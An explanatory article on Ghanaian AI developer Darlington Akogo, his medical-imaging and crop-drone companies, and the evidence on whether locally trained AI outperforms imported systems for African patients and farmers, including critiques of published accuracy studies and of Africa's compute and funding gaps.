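# Darlington Akogo on African-built AI and who controls AI development

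## Who is Darlington Akogo, and what does he argue?

Darlington Akogo is a Ghanaian AI developer and entrepreneur based in Accra. He runs minoHealth AI Labs, whose software interprets medical images, and KaraAgro AI, which checks drone images of farmland for disease and other problems. He also founded the Runmila AI Institute, which teaches AI and data science. He has argued in talks, interviews and a newspaper essay that Africans should develop AI for African problems, and he has predicted that the continent will become a leader in the field.

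The case matters beyond his companies because a small number of firms, most of them American or Chinese, make the AI models that much of the world uses. A Ghanaian hospital that wants software to read its X-rays can buy from one of those firms, buy from someone who builds on their work, or look for a supplier closer to home. Akogo has spent about a decade trying to be such a supplier.

### From a hospital queue to models that learn

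Akogo traces his interest in medical software to a long wait at a hospital. As he told it in 2023, in Ghana Business News' *Darlington Akogo and MinoHealth transforming healthcare in Ghana with artificial intelligence*, he got up at about 4:30, reached the hospital around seven, lost his temper with people who jumped the queue, and saw an ear specialist after noon. That article places the hospital at Akosombo, in the Eastern Region, while a Stanford Social Innovation Review profile places it in Accra. Accounts of his early career also disagree on dates, but they agree on what he took from the visit.

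He first thought the hospital lacked a proper appointment system, like those he knew from Italy, so he started to build one. He changed his mind after reading and talking to people, because Ghana was short of clinicians and an appointment system would not add any. The Stanford Social Innovation Review profile, which dates from late 2023 at the earliest, reports 93 certified radiologists (doctors who specialise in reading medical images) for a population of 32 million. By those numbers, there is one for about every 344,000 people, although the profile gives the ratio as one for every 800,000. Akogo gave a similar count, about 100, in the 2023 interview and added that some regions had no radiologist.

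So he asked whether software could do part of a clinician's work, starting with pneumonia. He began by writing rules of the kind "if the patient has a fever, a cough and fast breathing, report pneumonia." He found that other conditions can cause the same symptoms, so each rule needed exceptions and the exceptions needed rules of their own, with no end that he could see.

A radiologist who suspects pneumonia looks at an X-ray for opacity, patches of lung that appear whiter than they should. Akogo decided to stop trying to describe such patches and "just collect the data", as he told Ghana Business News. He settled on deep learning, a kind of machine learning that works roughly as follows. Developers assemble training data, the examples a model learns from, which in this case are X-rays labelled as pneumonia or no pneumonia. The model is a long series of calculations with many adjustable numbers,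 called parameters. It takes in the brightness of each point in an X-ray and calculates a probability of pneumonia. The parameters start out more or less random, so the first outputs are useless. The training program compares each output with the label, calculates how to shift every parameter to reduce the error slightly, makes the shifts, and repeats the process thousands of times with more images. Nobody writes a rule for opacity, and the finished parameters reflect whatever patterns in those X-rays went along with the label.

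Anyone who wants to build such systems in Accra needs compute for all that arithmetic. Compute is the processing power, mostly specialised chips, used to train and run AI models. A model can only learn patterns that are in its training data, so it also matters whose lungs were X-rayed and whose machines took the images.

### What the companies do

A clinician who uploads an image to minoHealth's platform gets an interpretation in under a minute. The chest X-ray tool covers 14 conditions, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review, and each reading costs $2 after the first ten, which are free. Akogo has described medicine as a harder market to enter than finance. A regulator will let a payment app operate once satisfied that it can send money, but a diagnostic tool needs validation because lives depend on it. Akogo told Ghana Business News that health officials would not listen to him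 until he had published research with the biomedical engineer Xavier-Lewis Palmer.

KaraAgro started with a phone app that identified a plant's disease from a farmer's photograph. TechCabal's *Farming takes flight* (2025) recounts that this left the farmer with most of the work, since someone still had to walk the field and spot the sick plants. The company switched to drones, which photograph the whole field, and to software that marks diseased trees, crops that need water and rows that need fertiliser. Ghana's Ministry of Food and Agriculture and the German development agency GIZ use the tools, and KaraAgro's staff have toured the country's cashew-growing regions teaching extension officers (advisers who visit farms) to fly the drones and interpret the results. Plant breeders also use the software to compare thousands of experimental varieties of cowpea, soybean and maize. KaraAgro's paying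 customers are mainly medium-sized and large farms, and development agencies often subsidise the price for smallholders.

Akogo gives the same reason for both businesses. "The bottleneck is skilled labour," he told TechCabal. He said Africa cannot train agronomists, soil scientists and plant pathologists fast enough, so he wants to put their knowledge into cheap software. The same reasoning applies to radiologists, who take years to train and can read only so many images in a day, while a working program can run in every clinic with a connection.

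He is less careful about how much this would achieve. In *Why America is Africa's best partner in the AI race*, a 2025 episode of the podcast Limitless Africa, he said that African farmers lose half their yields and that dealing with problems such as pests and disease could almost double the continent's food production. Production would rise that much only if farmers could recover nearly all of the loss. After a disease is spotted from the air, the farmer still has to be able to treat it.

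In an essay about Accra as a place to run an AI company, Akogo recounts how Runmila grew out of introductory sessions on AI. About half a dozen people attended minoHealth's first AI event in Ghana, in July 2018. Akogo then partnered with Global Lab Ghana, a local community of science students and teachers. At one of the introductory sessions, several young founders of technology companies asked for proper training, and he responded with Runmila's short courses in deep learning.

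### The argument, claim by claim

The essay is also the fullest statement of his views in his own words. The *Financial Times* appears to have published it first, because an extract on Africa.com, *Accra has Grown into an Important AI Hub for Africa*, credits the newspaper. Ghanaian sites reprinted the full text, and Homebase TV's copy, *Accra provides lessons on how to run an AI start-up* (2023), is dated 20 September 2023.

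The essay and his interviews contain several claims that a reader could accept or reject one at a time. The shortage of clinicians is a reason to use AI in Ghana, but preferring African-built AI requires a separate reason. If a company in Boston sold a tool that read Ghanaian chest X-rays just as well for the same $2, the queue at Akosombo would shorten just as much. Akogo does not argue against using foreign systems anywhere in the essay.

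Akogo argues partly from design, saying that African problems need systems made for them. His best evidence comes from KaraAgro's own mistakes. Many of the farmers it wanted to reach had little experience with digital tools, so the company stopped treating the farmer as the user and sent people to fly the drones and pass on the findings. He now imagines a device with two buttons, one to collect data and one to send it. "Even if the AI works, it means little if farmers can't operate it," he told TechCabal. This is persuasive evidence for working closely with users, but a foreign company with a patient team in the cashew regions could learn the same lesson, and an Accra company that never left the city could miss it.

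Another part of the argument is that AI models must be trained on African examples. In the Limitless Africa episode, the host, Claude Grunitzky, says that Africa needs AI trained on data from its own land and bodies. Akogo does not say this there, but his projects put the idea into practice. GhanaWeb's *The story behind why Bill Gates invited this Ghanaian AI developer* (2023) outlines a minoHealth project, with Gates Foundation money, to build a system that writes reports on medical images and answers clinicians' questions about them. The plan was to fine-tune a model that handles both text and pictures, using labelled images and their reports from health facilities across Ghana and the rest of Africa. Fine-tuning means taking a model that has already learned a good deal about language and images in general and training it further on a smaller, specialised set of data to adapt it to the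 job.

Akogo described the project in grander terms. "We are building a foundation model for all of radiology!" he told GhanaWeb. A foundation model is a large general model that others adapt to particular tasks, and training one from scratch takes far more data and compute than fine-tuning an existing one. Both descriptions can be true, since a model fine-tuned on enough radiology data might serve as the base for many narrower tools. But they suggest different accounts of who built what. Fine-tuning adds African data to the system, but the starting model and the choices that went into it still come from its original developer.

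Akogo offers the most direct testimony for his claim that Africans can acquire the skills. In the text on MyJoyOnline, he writes that Ghana had gone from the half-dozen listeners of 2018 to more than 1,000 young "AI engineers, data scientists and enthusiasts". The figure is hard to use because an enthusiast may never have trained a model. Still, the growth he describes took about five years, and some of those people went to work at his own companies. By 2025 he wanted Africa to export AI skills. He argued on Limitless Africa that the world is short of AI talent, that Africa has a young population, and that "we could be the ones that provide those AI skills". Adewale Yusuf, founder of the Nigerian online school AltSchool Africa, was sceptical in the same episode, although he sells training himself. He thought that courses do little without jobs to follow, and that too few people were talking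 about electricity, data centres and roads.

Akogo's boldest claim is that Africa can compete with anyone. He writes in the essay that Africa's youthful population could, with AI, "do what China did with manufacturing", but he doesn't develop the comparison further. China used a huge workforce to fill foreign orders, often with foreign machinery, while building up its own companies. This model fits exporting AI skills fairly well, and it allows for dependence on outsiders in the early years. It fits less well as a route to leadership, because building large AI models also takes enormous amounts of compute, which a young population doesn't provide.

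Akogo predicts that within five years, "Africa will be considered a global dominant force in the AI race". Counting from the essay's publication, that period ends in September 2028, a little under two years from now. He does not say who would consider Africa dominant, or whether the measure is models, companies, engineers or users. In support, he says that many African countries have begun work on AI governance, that most major cities have an AI community and that the start-up scene is maturing. These are signs of activity, but he does not compare Africa with other regions, as a claim of dominance requires.

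Akogo thinks the contest to control AI is real. On Limitless Africa, he called AI the most important technology in human history and said "whoever controls AI controls the world", a line he credited to Vladimir Putin. He also said that no one needs AI more than the global South, Africa above all. That need conflicts with the goal of control, because a region in great need of a technology has good reason to take it from whoever offers it soonest, even if the supplier keeps control.

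Akogo may have spoken more fully about building AI rather than importing it in three other appearances, but the published accounts of them are other people's summaries. The notes to Unlocking Africa's *AI in African Healthcare*, an episode of 15 September 2025, list the radiologist shortage, trust in new technology and the training of African talent among the topics, but quote none of his answers. The Chinese state broadcaster's blurb for its film *Faces of Africa—Darlington Akogo* (CGTN, 2026) presents him as proof that African ingenuity can rival the biggest technology firms. Citi Newsroom's report on his talk at a business festival in Accra on 7 June 2024 paraphrases him throughout.

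### Partners and customers abroad

In that Accra talk, Citi Newsroom reported, Akogo argued that Ghana should work with development agencies to get the most out of AI. He does not advocate self-sufficiency. When Kanterian (2022), in *Entretien avec Darlington Akogo, l'expert en IA*, asked why he had gone to an AI conference in Cannes, he said it was a chance to meet people from around the world and that he had found potential investors, partners and advisers there. minoHealth AI Labs (2024) lists among its projects a handheld device for detecting malaria and other infectious diseases, on which it is Imperial College London's AI partner, with British public funding.

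He also looks for customers abroad. In 2022 he told Kanterian that his three-year target was "100 million AI powered solutions globally", without explaining what would count as one. He spoke to Stanford Social Innovation Review of more than a billion diagnoses, for patients in the United States, Asia and South America as well as Africa, and the company was then setting up an American operation. The essay claims users in more than 20 countries, and CGTN puts the figure for a later product at more than 50. These counts don't show how many patients the software has reached, because a single doctor using it is enough to add a country.

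Akogo writes in the essay that Ghanaians and other Africans were sceptical of AI when he started, and that "the international partnerships, funding and backing" his companies had won considerably reduced that scepticism. Organisations in Ghana and elsewhere on the continent then began approaching him.

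## Does AI trained elsewhere work worse for Africans?

AI trained elsewhere sometimes works much worse for Africans, though in other tests imported systems have matched radiologists. This matters to Akogo's case because his projects use African data to train models that interpret African X-rays and crop photographs. That work would be hard to justify if a program trained in California or Shanghai worked just as well in Accra.

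### How a model loses accuracy away from home

A model can be less accurate when the images it is used on differ from those it was trained on. This difference is called distribution shift. Equipment is one cause, since an older X-ray machine or a clinic that saves its files at low resolution produces images with different contrast and detail, even if the lungs are the same. Patients also differ in age, build and past illnesses.

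The other diseases in an area also affect how well AI works. Silicosis, a scarring of the lungs from inhaled silica dust, is common among former gold miners in southern Africa and largely absent from public X-ray collections. On an X-ray it can hide tuberculosis (TB) or look like it. *The Case for Local AI Development* (Terespolsky, Yassi and colleagues, 2026) compares how existing programs did on two tasks with such miners. Programs are usually scored by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a program rates a randomly chosen patient with the illness above a randomly chosen one without it. A perfect program scores 1 and a coin toss 0.5. The best score was above 0.98 for separating diseased lungs from normal ones, but 0.81 for picking out TB among cases of TB, silicosis or both.

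The labels in local medical records can also be wrong in ways that collecting more records doesn't fix. In his 2019 slides, *minoHealth AI Labs*, Akogo cites an analysis of children whom clinicians at a referral centre in Kumasi, Ghana, had diagnosed with malaria. About 40% of them actually had bacterial sepsis. Akogo was making a point about misdiagnosis, but a model trained on those diagnoses would learn to report sepsis as malaria.

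A model can also score well by relying on something unrelated to disease. Terespolsky and colleagues mapped which parts of an X-ray most affected the output of three ready-made models. The most accurate, at 95%, relied on a letter "J" in the corner of the film, while a model with 80% accuracy relied on the diseased spot. They show only one example image per model, so this doesn't establish how often each model relied on these features, but the "J" model could do worse at a hospital that marks its films differently.

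A positive result is less likely to be right where the disease is rarer, even if the model works exactly as well as before. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, 1% of whom are ill, using a test with 90% sensitivity (it flags 90 of every 100 ill people) and 90% specificity (it clears 90 of every 100 healthy people). The test flags 9 of the 10 ill people and 99 of the 990 healthy ones, so only 9 of its 108 positive results are right, or about 8%. If 10% are ill, it flags 90 of 100 ill people and 90 of 900 healthy ones, so 50% of its positive results are right. A hospital that relies on the 50% figure when it uses the same program to screen villages where 1% are ill will send 11 healthy people for further tests for every ill one.

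Distribution shift can increase the number of missed cases. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 75% on local images, the program misses 25 of every 100 ill patients instead of 10. The extra 15 go home reassured, and the clinic can't know this unless somebody checks the program against a laboratory test or a panel of specialists. Local validation means doing that check on cases from the place where clinicians will use the model, whoever built it.

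### What happened on African X-rays

The steepest fall in performance was in Ibadan, Nigeria. In *Detection of pneumonia in children through chest radiographs using artificial intelligence*, Togunwa, Babatunde and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 5,232 X-rays of foreign children, then tested it on 190 from two local centres, where two radiologists had agreed on each diagnosis. Accuracy fell from 86% on foreign test images to 58% on the local ones. Nearly all of the decline came from missed cases. The model found about 98% of the foreign children with pneumonia, but only 47 of the 97 Nigerian children who had it. By calculation from the published figures, it wrongly flagged about a third of the healthy children in both places.

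The researchers suspect differences in equipment and image resolution, but their design can't separate those from differences between the children. They also had no model trained on Nigerian images for comparison. The model they tested was a pilot, not a commercial product, and they had used the foreign test images to choose its settings, which inflates the 86%.

This kind of drop in performance also happens outside Africa. *NeuroPlast* (2026) includes a chest model trained on children in Guangzhou, China, and tested on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. It still caught 99% of pneumonia cases but cleared only 59% of healthy patients, so its errors were false alarms, unlike the Ibadan model's missed cases. The same paper reports that a skin-cancer model caught 45% of melanomas in Vienna but only 19% in Barcelona, though both are wealthy European cities.

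Commercial products have had mixed results. *Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia* (Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues, 2025) compared a Chinese program's output on 1,890 X-rays with laboratory tests for TB. The program's AUC was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.83). At the threshold needed to catch 90% of cases, the World Health Organization's recommended minimum for screening, specificity was 39%, far below the recommended 70%. The program flagged 1,234 people, of whom 261 had TB. Specificity was only 19% among people who had previously had TB, probably because healed TB leaves scars.

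Yet two other imported programs, CAD4TB and qXR, reached 0.85 or more on the same population. Google's TB model also performed as well as radiologists in a Zambian study in which many patients had HIV, according to AuntMinnie's *AI shows promise detecting TB in Zambia*, a report from a radiology conference. A buyer can therefore learn much more from testing a program on local patients than from knowing that it is imported.

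In *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted chest radiographs in tuberculosis screening*, Sule, Kyei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a general image model on TB X-rays, including some from Ghana. They didn't test the model without the Ghanaian images, so the study can't show how much those images helped. They compared the model with radiologists' reports on 1,010 patients at Korle Bu Teaching Hospital in Accra, and give 91% accuracy for the AI and 86% for the human reports. But the paper's raw counts contradict these figures. By the counts, the human reports caught all 323 TB cases and the AI caught 301, which would make the human reports slightly more accurate overall (about 97% against 95%). Until somebody resolves the contradiction, the study can't settle which did better.

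### Did minoHealth's AI beat the radiologists?

Akogo has put his own company's software through a similar comparison. Akogo, Sarkodie and colleagues (2022), in *minoHealth.ai*, gave the same 100 chest X-rays to two minoHealth models and to four radiologists working in Ghana, who had between 5 and 20 years' experience. Of the images, 59 came from Euracare, a top-tier diagnostic centre in Accra, 21 from a Stanford collection and 20 from a Vietnamese one. The task was to detect cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). These are the AUC scores:

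| Condition | minoHealth's two models | Radiologists, one by one | Radiologists' answers averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.89 and 0.97 | 0.77 to 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.96 and 0.91 | 0.75 to 0.86 | 0.89 |

In his 2023 essay, which MyJoyOnline reprinted, Akogo summed up the result as "AI outperformed the radiologists." Each model did score higher than each individual radiologist. On enlarged hearts, though, the four radiologists together beat one of the two models, and one model was also much worse than the radiologists at catching true cases. The paper more carefully describes the models as comparable to the radiologists' pooled performance, if not better.

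Even that conclusion is tentative, because the paper doesn't say who decided the correct diagnosis for each image, or how. Every score depends on those diagnoses, which serve as the reference standard. The paper also gives no confidence intervals. If about a third of the images showed an enlarged heart, a standard formula gives a margin of error of roughly 0.08 in each direction for a score of 0.89, which is more than the gap between the weaker model and the best radiologist.

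The scoring may also have favoured the software. A program gives each image a probability, and graded answers like these tend to get a higher AUC than yes-or-no answers. If the radiologists answered only yes or no, which the paper leaves unclear, one who correctly classified 85% of the ill patients and 85% of the healthy ones would score 0.85. A program that did equally well at one cut-off would usually score above 0.9, because the AUC also counts its other cut-offs. Averaging four yes-or-no answers produces a graded score, which may partly explain why the group did so much better than its best member.

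Akogo and colleagues then ran the models on a larger set of 561 X-rays from Euracare, where they scored between 0.91 and 0.98. The larger sample is reassuring, but no radiologists took part in this round, and only 21 of the images showed fluid around the lungs. All the images also came from one centre in the capital, and X-rays from a district hospital with an old machine would be a harder test.

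The results by country are the most relevant to the question of foreign AI. Both models scored above 0.9 on Ghanaian and American images. On the Vietnamese images, one model fell to 0.76 for enlarged hearts and the other to 0.83 for fluid. With 20 images this could be chance, and the models still did about as well as the radiologists or better. But if the drop is real, a Ghanaian program lost accuracy abroad, which is the reverse of the problem in Ibadan. That would matter for Akogo's plans, since he told Stanford Social Innovation Review that he also wants to serve patients in Asia and the Americas.

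### Cashew trees in the Bono region

The X-ray study didn't compare minoHealth's models with an imported one, and the paper doesn't describe their training data, so the study can't show that local data helped. The data behind Akogo's crop work is better documented. *Localized Data Work as a Precondition for Data-Centric ML* (Akogo, Samori and colleagues, 2023) describes KaraAgro's CADI AI (Cashew Disease Identification with Artificial Intelligence) project from the first farm visits to the finished app.

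KaraAgro's team flew a drone over cashew farms in Ghana's Bono region in November 2022 and January 2023, collecting 4,736 images in six days. Stephen Torkpor, an agricultural scientist at the University of Ghana, recommended three labels: insect damage, disease, and "abiotic" stress such as drought or lack of nutrients. He trained the company's data scientists to draw boxes around damaged areas, and they sent him the images they were unsure about. The team chose broad labels instead of naming particular diseases, partly because it wanted a general early-warning tool and partly because it had limited resources for labelling.

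They trained a version of YOLO, a widely used family of models for finding objects in pictures. The best of 27 training runs reached a mean average precision of 0.648. The model draws boxes and gives each a confidence level. Average precision summarises what share of the boxes are right as the confidence threshold drops and the model finds more of the real damage. The 0.648 is the mean for the three labels, so it doesn't mean that the app diagnoses 65% of trees correctly. The model did well on insects but had trouble telling disease from abiotic stress, which is a problem for farmers because a fungicide won't help a tree that lacks water.

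The finished program runs on a desktop computer, mostly offline, and marks on a satellite map where the drone took each photograph. KaraAgro released the images, model and code for anyone to use. The team had talked to farmers, including women with small cashew plots, and learned that pests and diseases were among their most pressing worries.

Still, local data isn't necessarily representative. The project's documentation calls the collection "not representative" because it covers one region, on two visits, in a year when the trees bloomed late. Jayaprakash, Rajagopal and colleagues (2023) have a similar problem in *Cashew dataset generation using augmentation and RaLSGAN*. Their training images come from a single field, and they suggest adding other regions and seasons. Neither paper reports a test on the other team's trees, so a farmer in another part of Ghana can't tell from them which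 model would work better there.

### What clinicians and the public expect

*Nteasee* (Asiedu, Haykel and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google researchers, interviewed 50 experts on health and AI and surveyed 672 members of the public in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa. The experts often raised mistrust, colonial history and unrepresentative data. The team asked the clinicians among them to imagine a foreign diagnostic tool with several known limits. Nine said that worse performance for African Americans would weigh most in their decision, since most thought their own patients were similar. They were least worried that the tool had learned from a different imaging device, but they may be underestimating that problem, given what the Ibadan researchers suspect about equipment.

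The public was more positive, with about three quarters saying they would be likely to trust a health intervention that used AI, although only 33% would still use a tool that had proved less accurate for some group of people. The team also described a project to collect health data, telling some respondents that an international organisation, "HealthMax", ran it and the others that a local one, "HealthMax Afrique", did. The local name raised favourable ratings by about 5% on average and cut the share with high privacy concerns from 56% to 46%, but made no significant difference to worries about exploitation or colonialism. The respondents had all finished secondary school, read English very well and already knew the term AI, so rural patients might answer differently.

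Some failures are obvious without a study. In *The 3-question test African health AI fails quite often*, Okumu (2026), a Kenyan surgeon, describes how his foreign transcription software produced confident nonsense when a mother switched between Swahili and Sheng, an urban slang. He contrasts it with Intron Health's system, which the company's Nigerian founder built on recordings from 29 African countries.

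### Local data without local owners

Ugar (2024), in *Challenges and Prospects of Deploying AI and Machine Learning for Clinical Diagnosis*, argues that Africans should design their own medical AI because foreign systems are biased. He reasons that developers use health data from the place where they work, so a system designed outside Africa will lack African data.

That is often true in practice, but it doesn't have to be. A company in Beijing can pay a Ghanaian hospital for labelled X-rays and pay a Ghanaian team to test the resulting model. minoHealth may be a counterexample from the other direction. Africa Is a Country's *Africa and the AI race* reported in 2025 that Akogo had developed its models with data from Ghana, the United States and Vietnam. The article may have confused training with testing, since the 2022 study tested the models on images from those three countries. If the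 report is right, an African-built system was trained partly on foreign chest X-rays, which is sensible when local images are scarce.

So poor performance is a reason to use local data and local validation, but it isn't enough to justify local ownership. The usual reply is that local people are better placed to notice what data is missing and to collect it, and there is a fair amount of truth in this. The CADI AI team knew whom to ask about cashew diseases and could go back in another season. Collecting scans across Africa, as minoHealth plans to do in Grand Challenges' *Foundation Model for Radiology*, is presumably faster for a company that hospitals already know. But the Zambian researchers who found the weaknesses of the Chinese TB program did so without owning it, using X-rays, laboratory results and the developer's cooperation. A model built in Africa also isn't local to all Africans.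 One trained at a diagnostic centre in Accra still comes from elsewhere for a former gold miner in Lesotho, and Ugar himself objects to treating the continent as one place.

The argument from incentives is stronger. Terespolsky and colleagues accept that foreign vendors can buy local data, but doubt that many will bother for a disease like silicosis, which is common in a few places but rare worldwide. One commercial program has nonetheless detected silicosis in former miners with reasonable accuracy. They also warn that fine-tuning a foreign model on a small local collection can preserve the original's biases, so someone must be willing to do the harder work of building from local data. They have in mind publicly funded local teams that publish their data and failures. minoHealth, by contrast, charges per scan and hopes to sell on several continents, so it also has commercial reasons to pass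 over a disease that few paying customers have.

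## Can Africans build their own AI, and what still comes from abroad?

Africans already build specialised AI systems. Akogo's two companies in Accra have trained models to find enlarged hearts on X-rays and sick cashew trees in drone photographs. But minoHealth's reported funders are all foreign, and so are the makers of the chips. Akogo's most ambitious product, a medical language model called Moremi AI, is probably also built on someone else's model.

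### People and data

Akogo writes on MyJoyOnline that the young founders who prompted him to start Runmila belonged to MEST, a programme that trains and funds technology entrepreneurs from across Africa. So some of the first people to take Runmila's courses probably came from outside Ghana.

A competition gives a better idea of people's skills than Akogo's count of more than 1,000 engineers and enthusiasts in Ghana, because everyone who entered had at least produced a model. Runmila and Zindi, a platform for data-science contests, invited entrants to build a model that tells chest X-rays showing TB from normal ones. *Democratizing quality healthcare*, Akogo's slides from February 2024, reports 1,148 entries from 327 data scientists in 42 countries, with a winning score of 99.4%. But Akogo doesn't say how many of them were Ghanaian, and entrants from 42 countries can't all have learned their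 skills from Runmila.

Local teams can also collect data. minoHealth is working with Makerere University in Uganda on images of blood smears for detecting malaria. Africans do the collecting and the modelling, and the money comes from Lacuna Fund, an outside funder that pays for machine-learning datasets.

### The model underneath

The plan for Moremi was to fine-tune an existing model, which is how a lab with little compute can have a large one. Suppose a big company trained the original on 10 trillion fragments of text, and minoHealth then trained it further on 100,000 medical reports of 1,000 fragments each. Each fragment takes about the same amount of arithmetic, so minoHealth's 100 million fragments would need roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original compute. Scans would add to this, but the total would still be tiny by comparison.

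The starting model's release terms partly determine how much such a system depends on the original developer. If the model is open-weight, anyone with suitable hardware can download its trained parameters and run it, so minoHealth could keep its copy even if the developer lost interest in Ghana. If the model stays on a foreign company's servers, that company can raise the price or withdraw the model.

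minoHealth hasn't made clear which of these applies. Its technical report, *Moremi AI*, names no starting model, either in the main text or in the appendices. It has no section on training at all, so a reader can't learn what data or how much compute went into the system. The report is undated, but it cites papers from 2024. It's possible that minoHealth trained Moremi from scratch, though the company doesn't claim this, and it would have needed far more money than the one grant whose size is public.

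### How good is Moremi AI?

minoHealth tested Moremi on more than 30 medical tasks. These are some of its best and worst results:

| Task | What the model had to do | Score | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, medical part | Answer multiple-choice questions on medicine | 79.0% | 25% |
| Breast tumours | Call a tumour benign or malignant from laboratory results | 96.2% | 50% |
| Malaria | Decide whether a blood sample contains parasites | 80.3% | 50% |
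| CheXpert | Sort chest X-rays by eight kinds of finding | 50.9% | About 13%, if each image has one finding |
| Tuberculosis | Tell X-rays with TB from normal ones | 51.3% | 50% |
| VQA-RAD | Answer questions about radiology images, some yes-or-no and some open | 32.4% | Depends on the question |
| Breast tissue | Tell one type of breast cancer from other tissue in microscope images | 15.9% | 50% |

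Moremi's highest scores came mostly on cases presented as words or numbers. The breast tumour test contains only laboratory values, not mammograms, and much simpler programs can often classify such values well. Moremi also did reasonably well on some image tasks, including malaria.

The X-ray results are poor for a project that Akogo introduced as a foundation model for all of radiology. On TB, Moremi did about as well as chance. On CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford, it did much better than chance but was wrong about half the time. VQA-RAD is the closest test to the use described in the grant, where a clinician asks the system about a scan, and Moremi got two thirds of those questions wrong.

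The 15.9% is strangely low, because random guessing would get about half of those images right. Perhaps the scoring program couldn't read many of the answers, or the model put nearly every image in the rarer class. minoHealth lists the result among the model's limitations but doesn't explain it.

Yet in the same document, the company rates Moremi's written reports on chest X-rays, pathology slides and retinal images as "excellent", without giving its criteria. As evidence it offers two examples, each next to a radiologist's report on the same image, and it concedes that Moremi's findings tend to have less detail. A system that can't tell TB from healthy lungs seems unlikely to write excellent chest X-ray reports, unless a different model writes them.

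minoHealth's older and narrower models scored about 0.9 or higher on the Ghanaian X-rays in the 2022 study. Those AUC scores aren't percentages of correct answers, and the conditions were different, so this isn't a strict comparison. But the 99.4% in Runmila's contest, on the same kind of task where Moremi got 51%, suggests that for chest X-rays a small model built for one job may still be the better tool.

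None of these scores shows how Moremi would do with African patients. Most of the test sets are public, and minoHealth's descriptions of them don't mention African patients. According to an appendix, the sets without a listed source, which include the malaria images, came from private partners. Some of those sets may be Ghanaian, but minoHealth doesn't name the partners.

Another weakness of public test sets is that their images and answers may have been in the training data of Moremi or of the model it was built on. That would inflate Moremi's scores, and minoHealth doesn't mention checking for it. The company also doesn't compare Moremi's medical scores with any other model's, so readers can't tell what its own training added. The plan Grand Challenges published included field tests with clinicians and with people from different groups, but the technical report contains none. minoHealth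 calls the models "production-ready" in the report's introduction, but in the conclusion it describes them as a beta version and says users should verify every answer.

### Who uses the software, and who has approved it?

In his slides of February 2024, Akogo counted minoHealth users in 54 countries, up from his earlier count of more than 20. The slides also describe the company's generative model as still in development, so the 54 must refer mainly to the older platform. CGTN later gave a similar figure for "Moremi bioagent", and may have attached the old platform's count to the new product. CGTN also said the product produces diagnoses and treatment plans, but minoHealth's report *Moremi Bio Agent* describes it as a model for designing proteins and chemical compounds.

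The 54 countries may also include some where people only signed up. *Improved Chest Pre-Diagnosis X-Ray launched by MinoHealth* (Awumah, 2023) reports that when minoHealth launched an improved chest X-ray tool in 2023, patients could register through a Google or LinkedIn account. Regular use in a hospital would be stronger evidence than sign-ups. Africa Is a Country reported in 2025 that minoHealth helps doctors at Korle Bu get results faster, but did not give the number of patients.

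The evidence of regulatory approval is also second-hand. GhanaWeb's *Ghanaian tech group develops an AI tool to aid in health diagnosis* (2024) reported that Ghana's Food and Drugs Authority had certified minoHealth's tool, and Africa Is a Country also mentioned the authority's approval. Neither cited a certificate or specified a version. In February 2024, Akogo's slides already described the radiology system as certified. Later that year, GhanaWeb wrote that the team had revamped the tool, which could now prescribe medicines and recommend treatment. Approving software that draws boxes around spots on an X-ray is very different from approving software that prescribes drugs, so a hospital should check which version the certificate covers. *AI in Ghanaian Hospitals* (2026) reported that Ghana was still writing its rules for AI in October 2026.

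### Money

The Gates Foundation's grant for the language model was $99,534. It was one of nearly 50 grants of up to $100,000 each from a $5 million programme, which the foundation mentions on its page about Akogo, *A scientist uses AI to give Africans control of their health*. According to Africa Is a Country, a top Nvidia chip costs an African buyer up to $40,000. At that price, the grant would buy two chips and leave about $20,000 for everything else.

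Stanford Social Innovation Review also lists Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Lacuna Fund as funders, but gives no amounts or conditions. Ghana Business News adds the German agency GIZ. Meta and OpenAI make language models, and Nvidia designs AI chips. All three stand to gain if African companies build on their products, though these accounts give no sign that they required minoHealth to do so.

For sales to replace the Gates grant, minoHealth would have to sell about 50,000 readings at $2 each, before server and staff costs. That may be feasible in a country of more than 30 million people, but public hospitals would need money to pay for the readings.

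African governments have promised money of their own. The magazine Africa Is a Country reported that participants at a 2025 summit in Kigali committed to a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent, but didn't explain where the money would come from. It compared this commitment with the Abuja Declaration of 2001, in which African states pledged 15% of their budgets to health. Only South Africa and Cabo Verde were meeting that target.

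Meanwhile, foreign organisations are paying to bring AI into African clinics themselves. *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* (Adegoke, 2026) describes a plan to reach 1,000 primary care clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. The $50 million budget is about 500 times minoHealth's grant, though the two sums aren't directly comparable because equipping 1,000 clinics is a much bigger job than building one model. Two of minoHealth's funders are backing the programme, which could become its largest customer or its strongest competitor.

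Other foreign companies and governments are becoming involved in African medical AI. In Rwanda, 45 doctors and nurses have been testing a system from the American company OpenEvidence and suggesting changes to it, according to Resolve to Save Lives' *45 Rwandan Clinicians Are Helping Shape Medical AI for Low-Resource Setting*. Whitehead (2026), in *WHO, UNDP and Japan Launch AI Health Programme in Ghana*, reports that Japan is paying for an AI health programme in Ghana run with two United Nations agencies. At a summit on medical AI in August, a speaker asked for Ghana's cooperation with China to include research, training and local innovation as well as products, according to Ghana News Agency's *Ghana, China push AI innovation in healthcare* (2026). Akogo would presumably agree, since partnerships of that kind helped him get started.

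### Chips, electricity and connections

Africa has very little compute. In *Africa Is Not Ready for the AI Era*, an essay for MIT's Kuo Sharper Center, Tiego Capital founder Kgothatso Meka describes speakers at a G20 event celebrating a rise from 80 to 2,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. That is one GPU for every 750,000 of Africa's 1.5 billion people. Meka adds that India's national programme has 38,000 GPUs and that Meta installed about 350,000 of one advanced type in 2024.

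The 2,000 are "sovereign" GPUs, so the count may leave out private ones. Cassava Technologies, led by the Zimbabwean entrepreneur Strive Masiyiwa, planned in 2025 to put 3,000 GPUs in South Africa and 7,000 in Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco and Egypt. Even if all 10,000 have arrived, they amount to less than 3% of what Meta added in that one year.

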